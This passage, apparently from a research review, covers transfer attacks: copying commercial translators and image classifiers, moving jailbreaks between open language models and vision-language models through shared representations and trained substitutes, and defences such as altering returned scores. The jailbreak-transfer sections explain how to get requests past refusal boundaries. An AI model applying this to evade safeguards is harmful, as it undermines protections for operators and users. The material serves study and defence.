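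For comparison, Wallace and colleagues also attacked Google using a network of the same type as the copy, trained on the same public dataset but with the dataset's own German translations instead of Google's. Its attacks transferred 8.8% of the time, about half as often as the copy's. Since the two networks differed mainly in whose translations they were trained on, most of the copy's advantage probably came from imitating Google.

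The gap was larger in a test on the researchers' own models. Gibberish attacks transferred from a copy to its target 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the same data. The researchers call the 11.5% figure a very rough baseline.

How closely a copy matched its service did not predict how easily the service was fooled. The copy of Systran was the closest by BLEU, and its transfer rate was the lowest of the three for gibberish but the highest for flips. These results can't show whether a closer copy makes attacks transfer better, because some services may be more fragile than others. The comparison on Google is more informative because it keeps the target the same.

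A low transfer rate matters less if the attacker can reuse a successful input, because they need to find it only once. The researchers also looked for phrases that would disrupt the translation of any sentence they followed. One such phrase made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its original ones, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two, compared with about 60 for random additions of the same length. Another phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and any text after it in 76 of 100 trials.

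Some of the errors could do harm. In one example, changing 100°F to 102°F in a call for help made the German translation give the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. Wallace and colleagues also cite a man's arrest after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". Nobody had attacked the system then, but an adversary could look for such errors.

### Image services attacked without a copy

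Copying a service's model is only worthwhile if the copy works better for transfer attacks than models the attacker can already download. Two studies of commercial image services tested substitute models that had not been trained on the services' outputs.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu's own models. They trained substitute models on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, some from scratch and others starting from a public network. They tested 180 combinations of substitute, training method and attack. For each combination, they altered the same 200 photographs and submitted the altered versions to the companies' models.

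Mao and colleagues first had to define success for services that return several labels with confidence scores and whose labels differ from ImageNet's. Amazon's service, for instance, labeled a picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence and "Baseball" with 78.9%. The researchers listed by hand which of a service's labels matched each ImageNet class and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They then counted how often a service no longer returned any correct label, and how often it returned the wrong label that the substitute model had given.

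| Service | No correct label returned | Substitute's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These figures are averages over all settings that used one family of substitutes, so they approximate what an attacker would achieve by picking a method at random. A service can return a correct label and the wrong one together, so Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first. The first column may also include photographs that a service would have mislabelled without any attack. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the companies, because the results depend on which classes they chose and how they matched labels.

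The rates are far below the 79% to 98% for digits. The comparison is rough because the perturbations, the tasks and the definition of success all differ, but the digit results still can't be used to estimate success rates against a large photograph service.

Mao and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the result. The identity of the service alone accounted for 64.5% of the variation in how often it lost the correct label. Adding the way the researchers had trained the substitute raised this only to 65.6%. Adding the attack method raised it to 89.9%, and adding the substitute's depth made no further difference. The choice among these substitutes therefore hardly mattered. None of them was a copy of the service, so the study can't show what difference a copy would have made.

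The attack method mattered more. Single-step methods, which use the whole perturbation budget at once, did best. Methods that look for the smallest change that fools the substitute did worst, about 12 percentage points behind. The gap between the two models' decision boundaries would explain this, because an input that barely crosses the substitute's boundary often won't cross the target's.

Starting from a public network made the substitutes much more accurate, but it changed the two measures in the table by no more than about 2 points, in opposite directions. This fits the laboratory finding that accuracy is a poor guide to transfer. Simpler substitutes did not transfer better, contrary to what Demontis and colleagues found. But Mao and colleagues judged simplicity by the number of layers and parameters, whereas Demontis and colleagues looked at how much a model's loss varies with its training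 data.

In a second task, classifying faces as male or female, average success rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7% across Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba.

An attacker can do much better by using the service's answers during the attack. *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used four public ImageNet networks as substitutes. The attack uses one substitute to alter an image, submits the image to the service, and uses the answer to choose the next substitute and the size of the next change. It reduces the change until the image looks nearly normal or the attacker reaches 1,000 queries. The paper tested the attack on four commercial services with two limits on the size of the change.

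| Service | Success, limit on total length of change | Average queries | Success, limit on each pixel | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90% | 171 | 70% | 335 |
| Microsoft | 90% | 133 | 90% | 133 |
| Baidu | 90% | 139 | 85% | 168 |
| Tencent | 100% | 30 | 90% | 108 |

The averages appear to count every failure as 1,000 queries, because methods that never succeeded average exactly 1,000. If so, the successful attacks on Amazon under the first limit took only about 80 queries on average.

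The test used 20 pairs of images per service, so 90% means 18 successes. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The services charged $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests, so even an attack that used its whole request budget would cost little.

Most of the advantage over Mao and colleagues' rates probably comes from repeated attempts. In a local test on ImageNet, a single attempt with the same basic attack succeeded 76.6% of the time, and the full method succeeded 99.1% of the time with an average of 91 queries. The attacker learns from the target's answers which of many candidates transferred, so no single substitute has to resemble the target closely.

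In local tests on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues also found that attacks using a ready-made substitute succeeded more often than attacks using a trained copy. Two existing methods used 4,000 queries to train a copy of the target. With a limit on how much each pixel could change, their untargeted attacks succeeded 12.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the target. Another method used an ordinary network trained on different photographs, without any queries to the target, and succeeded 73.1% to 92.6% of the time in a single attempt.

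Shen and colleagues attribute the copies' failure to the small number of queries. The comparison also involves different attack methods, so the quality of the copy may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison shows that a substitute trained on the target's answers can perform worse than one trained without them. The attacker who copied Google's translator had millions of answers, and that copy beat the alternative.

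Any of these companies may have replaced its models since the tests, and Wallace and colleagues said only that their attacks worked as of April 2020. The 2016 results are the least useful guide to a current service because they concern small classifiers of handwritten digits, at least one of them linear. The tests by Mao and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues are a better guide because they used ordinary photographs and the companies' own models. In all the tests, comparisons made on the same target are more likely than the success rates to hold for newer models.

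### Evidence of real attacks

The researchers who ran these tests were looking for weaknesses, and most reported their findings to the companies. In reply, Face++ encouraged Yu and colleagues to test its other services. The tests show that outsiders can copy or fool commercial models under the conditions tested, but not how often anyone does so for gain.

Security records don't fill that gap. The Proofpoint vulnerability entry described earlier documents a weakness that would let an outsider copy an email filter, but it doesn't show that spammers used such a copy to get their messages delivered. Kaspersky's published test of its own malware detector was also the work of a defender looking for flaws, so it provides little evidence about criminals.

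Wallace and colleagues write that companies have been caught copying rivals for commercial advantage. Their example, based on evidence from 2011, is that Bing copied Google's search results through browser toolbars. Such cases show that copying is practical and profitable, but they aren't transfer attacks, because a company that copies a rival's answers to improve its own product has no reason to attack the rival's model afterwards.

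Criminals may seldom need these methods, a view Apruzzese and others express in the title of their 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A spammer can keep rewording a message by hand and sending it to a test account until it gets through. Someone who wants to post a forbidden picture can crop it, blur it or cover part of it. These tricks require no substitute model or knowledge of machine learning. The changes can also be noticeable, whereas most experiments require them to be too small to notice. A spammer can alter any number of words as long as the message still arrives and persuades.

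Building a substitute model would still be worthwhile for an attacker who needs to get many inputs past the same target model, can rarely test them on it openly, and needs the altered inputs to look normal.

A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none took place. When a transfer attack works, the operator sees a wrong answer, and classifiers regularly give wrong answers when no one is attacking them. The input doesn't show which substitute model was used to produce it, and any queries used to build that model may have come from another account.

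Surveys of the people who build and run these systems, such as the one by Grosse and others, can show which threats worry them and which incidents they noticed. But like records, surveys undercount attacks, because respondents can't report attacks they missed and some won't disclose those they found. Both sources therefore give a minimum for how often attacks happen, while the field tests measure how often an attack would succeed if someone tried it. Estimating the danger requires both the number of attempts and their success rate, and only the success rate has been measured well.

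## Evidence from language and vision-language models

The commercial services described so far either label an input or translate it. A chatbot writes free text, so it has no fixed list of labels and no decision boundary in the usual sense. The closest equivalent is the division between requests it answers and requests it refuses.

### The refusal boundary

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. If we treat "answer" and "refuse" as two labels, the refusal boundary is where the model switches from one to the other. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful request across this boundary, so it corresponds to an adversarial example. An attacker can search for a jailbreak on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and then submit it to a hosted service.

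Perturbation size has no neat counterpart here, because a prompt can be any length as long as it still asks for the same thing.

Researchers can find signs of the boundary in a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the prompt. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can predict from these numbers, with high accuracy, whether a model will refuse a harmful request. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) also treats the separation of safe and harmful prompts in a trained model as a classification problem.

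Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, use a simpler tool that Arditi and others introduced in 2024, the refusal direction:

refusal direction = average representation of harmful prompts − average representation of harmless prompts

Adding this direction to the representation of a harmless prompt makes the model refuse the prompt, and subtracting the direction makes the model refuse harmful prompts less often.

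Ball and colleagues tested 10,000 jailbreaks for each of four small models from 2023 and 2024. A jailbreak was more likely to work on requests it was not made for if it pushed the representation far from the refusal direction, and if the request without the jailbreak only weakly activated that direction. This resembles the geometry of a flat boundary, where success depends on how far the input starts from the boundary and how far the change moves it. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a jailbreak transferred between them.

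Some services also run a separate safety classifier that checks prompts or answers. That classifier has an ordinary decision boundary, so the earlier results on copying and transfer apply to it directly. A jailbreak has to get past both the language model and the classifier, and a copy of the language model doesn't reproduce the classifier.

### Why agreement is hard to measure

Fidelity is easiest to measure when a model always gives the same input the same label. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, even an exact copy will agree with it on only half of the attempts.

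Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten responses to each jailbreak and had another language model score each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Whether a response is labeled a successful jailbreak also depends on the judge. A simple program that searches for stock refusal phrases will count a useless answer as a success. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often made this mistake and so overestimated transfer. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that did not refuse harmful requests but answered them with fluent, unusable text, such as descriptions of invented devices.

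Angell and colleagues therefore use two numbers for each prompt. A prompt's strength is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 1, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the highest score. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, at least one of ten independent attempts will work about 65% of the time.

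### Similar models share weaknesses

Because agreement on labels is hard to define, researchers mostly compare the models' internal representations. Angell and colleagues did this for 20 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters.

For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. They then counted how many of these neighbours two models had in common and divided by the number that appeared in either model's list. If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The prompts are all harmless, so two models can't score highly merely by refusing the same things.

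To measure transfer, the researchers ran 10,329 jailbreaks on every model. For each pair of source and target models, they calculated the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than one that failed. A value of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance.

This probability was never low for highly similar models, but it was also high for some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity did not guarantee safety. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues conclude that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

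The measure shows whether two models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, not how many of those jailbreaks work. A target that resists 99% of them would still score highly if the remaining 1% were the strongest on the source. A high value means that testing jailbreaks on the source helps an attacker predict which ones are most likely to work on the target, which was one of the advantages of a private copy.

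Jailbreaks that were stronger against the source model also transferred better. Similarly, changes that barely fooled a substitute image classifier did worst against commercial image services. Angell and colleagues add in the published version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), that jailbreaks in natural language transferred far more often than those in cipher. They suggest that natural-language jailbreaks act on representations the models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of one model.

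### Training a substitute on harmless answers

Angell and colleagues then tested Goodfellow's claim more directly by making substitutes more like their target. They trained three models on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also mixed in 5,120 examples of each substitute's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. The target never received a harmful request, so its operator would have seen only ordinary use.

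| Target | Substitute | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.10 to 0.12 |

The models in the Gemma pair shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours before training and about 59 afterwards. Few pairs of models in the earlier comparison had a similarity above 0.5, so this is a large change.

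Transfer improved for all three pairs. Among jailbreaks in the fixed collection, those that were strong on the substitute after its training worked better on the target than those that were strong on it before. New jailbreaks made on the trained substitute also worked better than those made on it before training, at every level of strength the researchers examined. A partial copy helped even though the attacker had collected no labels near the refusal boundary. For image classifiers, by contrast, labels from ordinary inputs often left the copy's boundary wrong where it mattered for the attack.

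The experiment doesn't establish that similarity caused the improvement. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer kept improving. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer. They also didn't train a substitute on another model's answers, which would have separated the effect of imitating the target from the effect of extra training. Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Google's translator. In the 2025 version of their paper, Angell and colleagues wrote that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, but in the abstract of the published version they wrote, more cautiously, that increasing similarity "systematically increases" it.

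Training barely changed the similarity between models from the same family, perhaps because they already had so much in common. A model adapted from a public one may also have much in common with it. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the public model's representations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to an unseen version of Llama 2.

### Where similarity is a poor guide

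Wertheizer and colleagues obtained a less clear-cut result with another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes CKA as a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two networks respond to the same inputs. It measures whether inputs that produce similar responses in one network also do so in the other, so it can compare networks of different sizes.

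One study measured the similarity of pairs of language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, by calculating centered kernel alignment (CKA) between their internal representations of harmful prompts. It then compared CKA with the rate at which jailbreaks transferred. Within a family of models, ranking pairs by CKA gave nearly the same order as ranking them by transfer rate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For pairs from different families, the correlation was −0.34, so jailbreaks tended to transfer slightly less between more similar models. Three other measures of similarity showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 between them.

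Differences between targets could produce this reversal. If well-trained models from different companies resemble one another and also resist more jailbreaks, transfer between them would be low despite their similarity. In a partial parallel from image classifiers, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* found that complex networks had lower CKA similarity scores with other networks but were more vulnerable.

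Another limitation is that the similarity between two models is the same in both directions, but transfer is not. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. They describe Llama 3.2 as more strongly safety-trained, so a jailbreak that succeeds on it may be more than strong enough for Qwen. An attacker choosing a substitute might therefore do better with a resistant model than with the most similar one.

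Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to reduce transfer by making a model less similar to others. They trained it to represent harmful prompts differently from a second model and added other objectives, including one that moved these representations towards the refusal direction. For Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, the transfer rate fell from 36% to about 1%.

This result is not evidence that similarity causes transfer. When the researchers left out the objective that reduces similarity, CKA on harmful prompts was 0.58 instead of 0.28, yet no jailbreaks transferred. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests also rose 32 percentage points above its original level, compared with 4 points for the full method. The other objectives were therefore enough to stop the transfer, and lower similarity mainly helped keep the model useful.

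Similarity and transfer may also have a common cause. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) trains pairs of models with controlled overlap in their data or tasks. Wertheizer and colleagues cite it as evidence that overlapping training data increases both similarity and transfer. Shared safety standards could have a similar effect, and *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) argues that differently built models refuse overlapping kinds of content.

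### Image attacks that rarely transfer

A vision-language model accepts both images and text. In a common design, one network turns the image into numbers, a smaller connector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image that makes one such model answer harmful requests has the same effect on others.

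The experiments used more than 40 open vision-language models, built on language models from 2023 and early 2024. An image made to attack a single model always worked on that model but never on another, even when the two shared an image network or a language model.

Attacking several models at once didn't help the attack transfer either. Images made using eight models together worked on all eight but on none outside the group. Liu and others had much more success with this approach on image classifiers.

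Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to nearly identical models. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

| Target compared with the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | – | about 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Same model after three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
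| Same starting point, training in two stages instead of one | – | no transfer |

All of these models shared an image network, a language model and a connector with the same initial weights. Even so, two more passes of training on the same data removed most of the attack's effect. Transfer declined gradually and was higher after 1.25 or 1.5 passes than after three.

The attack's score returned close to its maximum when the researchers made each image using eight models closely related to the target at once. Using two models also worked better than using one. The exception was again the model trained in two stages, which was not fooled by images made with any of the groups. An attacker can therefore succeed with several imperfect copies where one would fail, but few attackers would have eight near-copies of a private model.

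Schaeffer and colleagues point out that they had no mathematical definition of "highly similar" and that failing to find transferable images doesn't prove none exist.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation. Two models can respond to inputs in the same way while using different representations, so only attacks on the input should transfer easily.

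They prove this for a simple case. Let a network turn an input x into a representation φ(x) and multiply it by weights w to get its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose one network computes wᵀφ(x), and a second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the networks are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every input. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs equally.

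Suppose the attacker adds the same δ directly to each network's representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ). For example, suppose each representation has two numbers, which the second network stores in the opposite order. The first network outputs its first number, and the second outputs its second number. Adding 1 to the first number in each representation raises the first network's output by 1 but leaves the second's unchanged.

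If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network keeps only a fraction of its effect on the second. This fraction is a cosine, as it was for gradient alignment. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)) for an H-dimensional representation. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained and attacked ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the images designed to attack one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to the internal representations mostly failed to transfer, but occasionally succeeded at the first layer, where the classifiers had probably diverged least.

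For language models, changes to the internal representation transferred among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model with different further training. They almost never transferred between independently developed models. The researchers compared the models' representations in two ways:

| | Versions of one model | Independently developed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between representations | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
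| CKA | above 0.99 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Transfer of changes to the representation | consistent | very rare |

CKA didn't separate the two groups, because some independent models scored 0.99. CKA is unaffected by rotations, but a rotation defeats this kind of attack. The cosine separated the groups, but its values were all at one extreme or the other, so the comparison can't show how much transfer to expect at a cosine of 0.5.

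Gupta and colleagues argue that although an image jailbreak changes the input, as transferable attacks do, it behaves more like a change to the representation, because each model's connector converts images in its own way. No two of the models they compared had similar representations of images just after the connector. When the researchers bypassed the connector and attacked the representation that enters the language model, the attacks transferred. Text jailbreaks also transferred between these models, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

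The proof doesn't cover image jailbreaks. If two vision-language models gave the same output for every image and prompt, the same images would jailbreak both, however different their connectors were. So where Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaks failed to transfer, the models must have responded differently to the attacking images, even if they described ordinary photographs equally well. An attacker who copied a target's responses closely enough would still succeed.

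Gupta and colleagues list other limits: real networks differ by more than a rotation, the attacks on language models gave unstable results, and the models all used a separate connector. The 2025 paper calls aligned representations one property sufficient for transfer and allows that there may be others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version, makes the stronger claim that alignment is "the deciding mechanism" and extends the tests to ImageNet classifiers.

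### What kind of closeness helps

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the cosine between the two models' gradients was the best single predictor of transfer. The studies of language models compare representations instead, usually on ordinary prompts, so their measures have the same weakness as fidelity on a test set. These measures are also of little use to someone attacking a hosted service, who can't see the target's representations. But a developer can use them to check how closely a new model resembles public ones.

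When Angell and colleagues trained a substitute to imitate a fixed target, its similarity to the target on ordinary prompts rose along with transfer. Similarity did not predict transfer when Wertheizer and colleagues compared targets from different families. Among the commercial translators, too, the closest copy didn't always have the highest transfer rate. Similarity seems more useful for ranking substitutes against one target than for predicting which of several targets is most at risk.

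A substitute that only partly matches its target helps an attacker more with some kinds of input than with others. Attacks built on one of Zhang and colleagues' substitutes fooled the target almost every time, although the two models' gradients were only weakly aligned. Text jailbreaks transferred better after a modest rise in similarity between the models. Image jailbreaks lost most of their effect after a little extra training of the target. Part of the difference may come from the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues' attack was untargeted, whereas the image jailbreaks had to get useful answers to many harmful requests, which is closer to a targeted attack.

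Models that match questions to computer code, rather than writing answers, can also share weaknesses. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) found that an attack's gains on one such model generally predicted its gains on others, including closed-source ones.

The main results for chatbots come from open models released in 2023 and 2024. Even Wertheizer and colleagues, writing in September 2026, tested their method on models from those years with at most 14 billion parameters. Newer models could be easier or harder to attack through a substitute. Gupta and colleagues point to research suggesting that representations converge as models grow, which would give attackers a closer substitute without having to copy the target. Better safety training and separate classifiers would make these attacks harder.

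## Defences that make the target harder to copy

An operator can try to stop transfer attacks by preventing attackers from copying the model closely. Jagielski and colleagues sort the proposed defences into two groups, those that limit what each answer reveals and those that try to distinguish attackers from honest users. An operator can also make queries more expensive. All of these defences work only against substitutes trained on the target's answers, so they don't stop an attacker who trains on similar data or downloads a public model.

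Most tests of these defences measure the copy's accuracy but not how often attacks transfer from it to the target, so it is hard to judge how well the defences prevent transfer attacks. Accuracy is a poor guide to transfer, and a defence that lowers a copy's accuracy by ten percentage points may do little to protect the target.

### Returning less information

The operator can reveal less about the model by returning only the few highest scores, rounding the scores, or returning only the top label. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reports that, at the time, OpenAI's text services returned about 2% of the available information and AI21 Studio's returned about 0.03%.

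Hiding confidence scores also deprives honest users of useful information. A doctor who receives only the label "benign" can't tell whether the model gave it a score of 51% or 99%, and so can't use the score to decide which scans need a second look.

The operator gets little protection against copying in return for this loss. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied image classifiers with 50,000 queries, with and without access to the scores. In their strongest attack, which queries the target with ordinary photographs, using only labels lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 percentage points. The drop was much larger for a classifier of 200 bird species, at up to 23.4 points, probably because scores show which species the target finds similar.

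A target that returns only its top few scores may still give the attacker everything they need. Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 photographs to copy a classifier with 1,000 labels. Their copy's top-five fidelity, a looser form of fidelity that considers the five most likely labels, was 86.4% when the target returned every score and 86.7% when it returned only the top five.

An attacker who sees only labels can make up for the missing scores with more queries. Suppose the target labels one image a 3 and another a 7. The attacker can query the image halfway between them, keep the half of the line where the label changes, and repeat. Ten such queries locate a point on the decision boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. With scores, the attacker could have estimated roughly how far away the boundary was in fewer queries.

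Returning only labels, without confidence scores, may hinder transfer more than it hinders copying. *PRADA* reports that scores improved the transfer of adversarial examples, but labels alone were enough to make an accurate copy. In a review of 44 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that every paper that compared scores with labels got better copies with scores. An operator whose users don't need scores therefore has some reason to withhold them. But the label-only attackers in Moshruba and Parsa's experiments still achieved targeted transfer rates of around 50% on images of digits and clothing.

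Restricting outputs has a clearer effect on attempts to calculate the exact weights. Jagielski and colleagues say their method needs precise numbers, so it fails if the model returns only labels, leaves out some scores or alters them. The label-only methods described earlier have since weakened that protection for small networks.

### Returning altered scores

The operator can change the scores slightly instead of hiding them, so that they remain useful but a model trained on them copies the target poorly. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes this as a search for changes that hinder copying as much as possible while doing minimal harm to legitimate use.

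The reverse sigmoid, an early defence of this kind, makes several different sets of underlying scores produce the same returned probabilities. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) tested it against attackers who knew about the defence and tried to undo it, and none fully recovered the original outputs. But Orekondy and colleagues found a simpler attack, which ignores the probabilities and trains the copy on the top labels, since the defence leaves those unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this restored most of the copy's accuracy.

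Prediction poisoning, a defence proposed by Orekondy and colleagues, aims to disrupt the training of the attacker's copy. The copy learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that best reduces its error on the target's answers. This direction comes from a gradient with respect to the copy's parameters, whereas adversarial examples are made using a gradient with respect to the input. The target's operator looks for altered scores that turn the direction of the copy's updates as far as possible from the one the true scores would give.

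The defence limits the total change to the scores to a budget b, counting increases and decreases alike. If the true scores for three labels are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a budget of 0.4 lets the operator move 0.2 from the first label to the third. The scores become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the top label stays the same. With a budget of 1, the operator could move 0.5 and return 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives an honest user the wrong label.

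To choose the change, the operator calculates, for each label, how the copy would learn if the answer were 100% that label. They pick the label that would turn the learning direction most and mix it into the true scores as far as the budget allows. Since the operator can't see the attacker's model, they use a stand-in network with random weights for the calculation. The defence therefore also relies on a kind of transfer, because scores chosen to mislead the stand-in must mislead the attacker's model too.

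Orekondy and colleagues tested this defence on six image classifiers against four copying methods. On MNIST, it lowered the target's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, while reducing one copy's accuracy from 87.3% to 35.7% and that of a copy made with ordinary photographs from 99.1% to 69.8%. On the bird classifier, it lowered the target's accuracy by 2 points and reduced the accuracy of a copy made with ordinary photographs from 65.1% to 41.9%.

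Users who rely on the scores are worse off than these figures suggest. On MNIST, pushing the strongest copy's accuracy below 80% required changing the scores by an average of 0.95, which means moving almost half of the total probability to the wrong labels.

The alteration also mostly slows the copy's learning rather than reversing it. When the defence had access to the attacker's parameters, an alteration budget of 1 turned the learning direction by an average of 24.9 degrees on CIFAR-10. The cosine of that angle is 0.91, so most steps still improved the copy.

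The attacker again did best by training on labels alone. This bypassed the variant that always preserves the top label. It didn't fully defeat the standard variant, which sometimes returns a wrong label, and the copy remained 9 points less accurate than without the defence. Querying each image several times did not help, because the defence calculates its alteration from the image, so the alteration doesn't average out as random noise does.

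### Steering the copy in one direction

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that alterations chosen separately for each query can push the copy in opposite directions and cancel out. Their method, gradient redirection, alters every answer to push the copy in the same fixed direction.

For each label, the operator calculates how far a unit of probability on that label would push the copy in the chosen direction. Suppose the values for the three labels above are −1, 0 and 2. The true scores push the copy by 0.7 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.5, which is against the chosen direction. To increase the push, the operator moves probability from the label with the lowest value to the label with the highest. Moving 0.2 changes the push to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this greedy rule gives the largest possible push for a given budget.

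Gradient redirection also takes much less computation than prediction poisoning, which needs a separate calculation for each label, and that can mean hundreds for one query. Gradient redirection takes about as much computation as running the stand-in network four times, however many labels there are.

The table compares the defences when each lowers the target's accuracy by one percentage point. The attacker had photographs of the same kinds of objects that the target recognises. Adaptive misinformation (third column) gives misleading answers to queries that look unlike the target's training data.

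| Target | Copy's error, no defence | Adaptive misinformation | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 9.0% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 35.5% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Birds, 200 species | 40.3% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 54.1% |

Gradient redirection did best in each row, but the CIFAR-10 copy still classified 83.6% of images correctly. If the operator limits the average change in the scores to 0.1, the copy's error rises only from 9.0% to 9.5%.

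These results also depend on a generous assumption about the defender. Mazeika and colleagues trained the stand-in network on the attacker's queries, as if the attacker had sent them all in one batch before training began. A real operator would see those queries mixed with other users' queries and would have to keep updating the stand-in as new queries arrived.

Attackers who discarded the altered scores and trained only on the top label usually got a worse copy. They did better only when the defence changed the scores a lot. Later attacks try to recover the true scores. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes one that submits several slightly different versions of each image and averages the answers. *QUEEN* (2024) lists another that trains a separate network to turn altered scores back into normal ones. An operator can judge a new defence by how well it withstands these attacks, because an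 attacker who notices that the scores look odd will probably try them.

Neither Orekondy and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues measured whether adversarial examples made on the damaged copies still fooled the target. A copy trained on wrong scores may have a distorted boundary even where its labels are right, as happened with the spiking network, and this could make attacks less likely to transfer. But the copy may still learn enough about the task for attacks to transfer, as they do between separately trained models.

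### Randomness as a defence

The random input encoding in Moshruba and Parsa's spiking networks works like a defence that adds noise to the labels, and it is one of the few whose effect on transfer has been measured directly. On the digits, attackers overcame it by repeating each query, which took five times as many queries per label.

The randomness also affected honest users, although it caused almost no trouble on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the network gave its usual label only 80.9% of the time, so a user who submitted the same photograph twice could easily get two different answers. The spiking network was also 7.7 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary one, though its design may account for part of the gap.

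### Text outputs

An operator whose system returns text, such as a translation or a chatbot's answer, can choose between different wordings instead of altering a short list of scores. Wallace and colleagues, who copied the commercial translators, also proposed a defence. As Mazeika and colleagues describe it, the system generates several candidate translations and returns one that would mislead a copy's training. Wallace and colleagues report that the defence reduced both the quality of the copy and the success of attacks transferred from the copy to the original. It also made translations somewhat worse and the service slower.

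Work on chatbots has focused on distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. In 2025, Savani and others proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how a model picks its words so that its written reasoning remains useful to readers but is poor training data for a student model. They measured the student's performance on mathematics problems and did not test whether jailbreaks transferred.

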